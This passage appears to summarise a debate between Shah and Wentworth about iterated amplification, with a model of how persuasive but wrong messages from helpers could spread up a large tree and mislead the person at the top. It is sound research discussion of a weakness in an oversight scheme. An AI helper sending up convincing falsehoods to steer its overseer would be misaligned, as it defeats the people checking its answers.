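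*How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?* (Vélez, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a group to update its beliefs when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone has lost a key, and 40% of a large group believe it is in the kitchen, 30% in the hall, 20% in the bedroom and 10% in the garden. A search then rules out the kitchen. Each member of a new group picks people from the old group at random until they find one whose belief fits this evidence, and adopts that belief. Now 50% believe the key is in the hall, 33% in the bedroom and 17% in the garden, which are the probabilities a statistician would calculate. Nobody had to do the calculation or consider more than one belief at a time. But the procedure can only choose among ideas that somebody already has, so it can't find a key left in the car if nobody thought of the car.

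Shah's third point was that a large enough group could use strategies that no human organisation could. If each helper can ask two others, then 100 rounds of iterated amplification, the training method described earlier, would approximate a group of about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, helpers. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and that Shah needed some reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah accepted that size is an advantage only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one at every stage.

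Wentworth was more convinced by the point about teaching a method once, but said its supporters should then make testing such methods on people a high priority. Shah and Wentworth each imagined working with copies of themselves, and both expected a small team to do better than one person. Shah thought a vast number would probably be fine too, though it was harder to picture. Wentworth expected the copies to do well mainly because they would choose not to use very many.

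The relay experiment had little influence on this disagreement, because Shah had predicted much of the result. Before anyone played, Shah guessed that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in relay, and that one player might solve an easier problem alone, ignoring the notes. Wentworth heard from a participant that successes usually happened this way. Ought's account includes the three players who built on each other's work, so not every success did.

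### How a persuasive error could spread up a tree

Wentworth's most interesting objection is that mistaken messages can reach the top of the tree even if every helper means well. A helper near the bottom might ignore its question and reply with a convincing but wrong argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The helper above may pass this on. In a very large tree, many such messages will appear, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest to resist, whether or not they are true.

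A simple model with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose each person consults $b$ helpers, and a persuasive error gets past each reader with probability $f$. If $q_{n-1}$ is the chance that a helper sends up such an error, the chance that the person above them also does so is

$$q_n = 1 - (1 - f\,q_{n-1})^b$$

While the chance is small, it grows by a factor of about $bf$ at each level. If each person has 100 helpers ($b = 100$) and readers miss 5% of these errors ($f = 0.05$), that factor is 5. If one in 1,000 people at the bottom makes such an error, the chance that one misleads the person at the top is 2.5% after two levels and 44% after four. Readers would have to catch more than 99% of these errors to stop them from multiplying.

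Narrower trees are safer. If each person consults only two helpers, as in Shah's example, readers need to catch only half of the errors. But Shah's tree has 100 levels, so an error that is harder to catch has many chances to spread. If such an error starts in one answer in a million and gets past 60% of readers, it would mislead the person at the top more than half the time.

The model assumes that a single error misleads anyone who believes it. People could outvote many errors by comparing several answers to the same question, though not an error that convinces most readers. The helpers could also change which messages they pass on. Vélez and colleagues describe a social network in which people who saw one another's decisions magnified their shared biases. A small change that made the network more likely to show decisions typical of an unbiased group removed this effect and kept the benefits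 of sharing. But the designers must know what an unbiased group would decide, which is harder when nobody knows the answer.

Wentworth thinks helpers who knew about this danger might be able to avoid it, but is not confident that they could. Wentworth would be much more optimistic if they could also run experiments, since an experiment can refute an argument that every reader found convincing.
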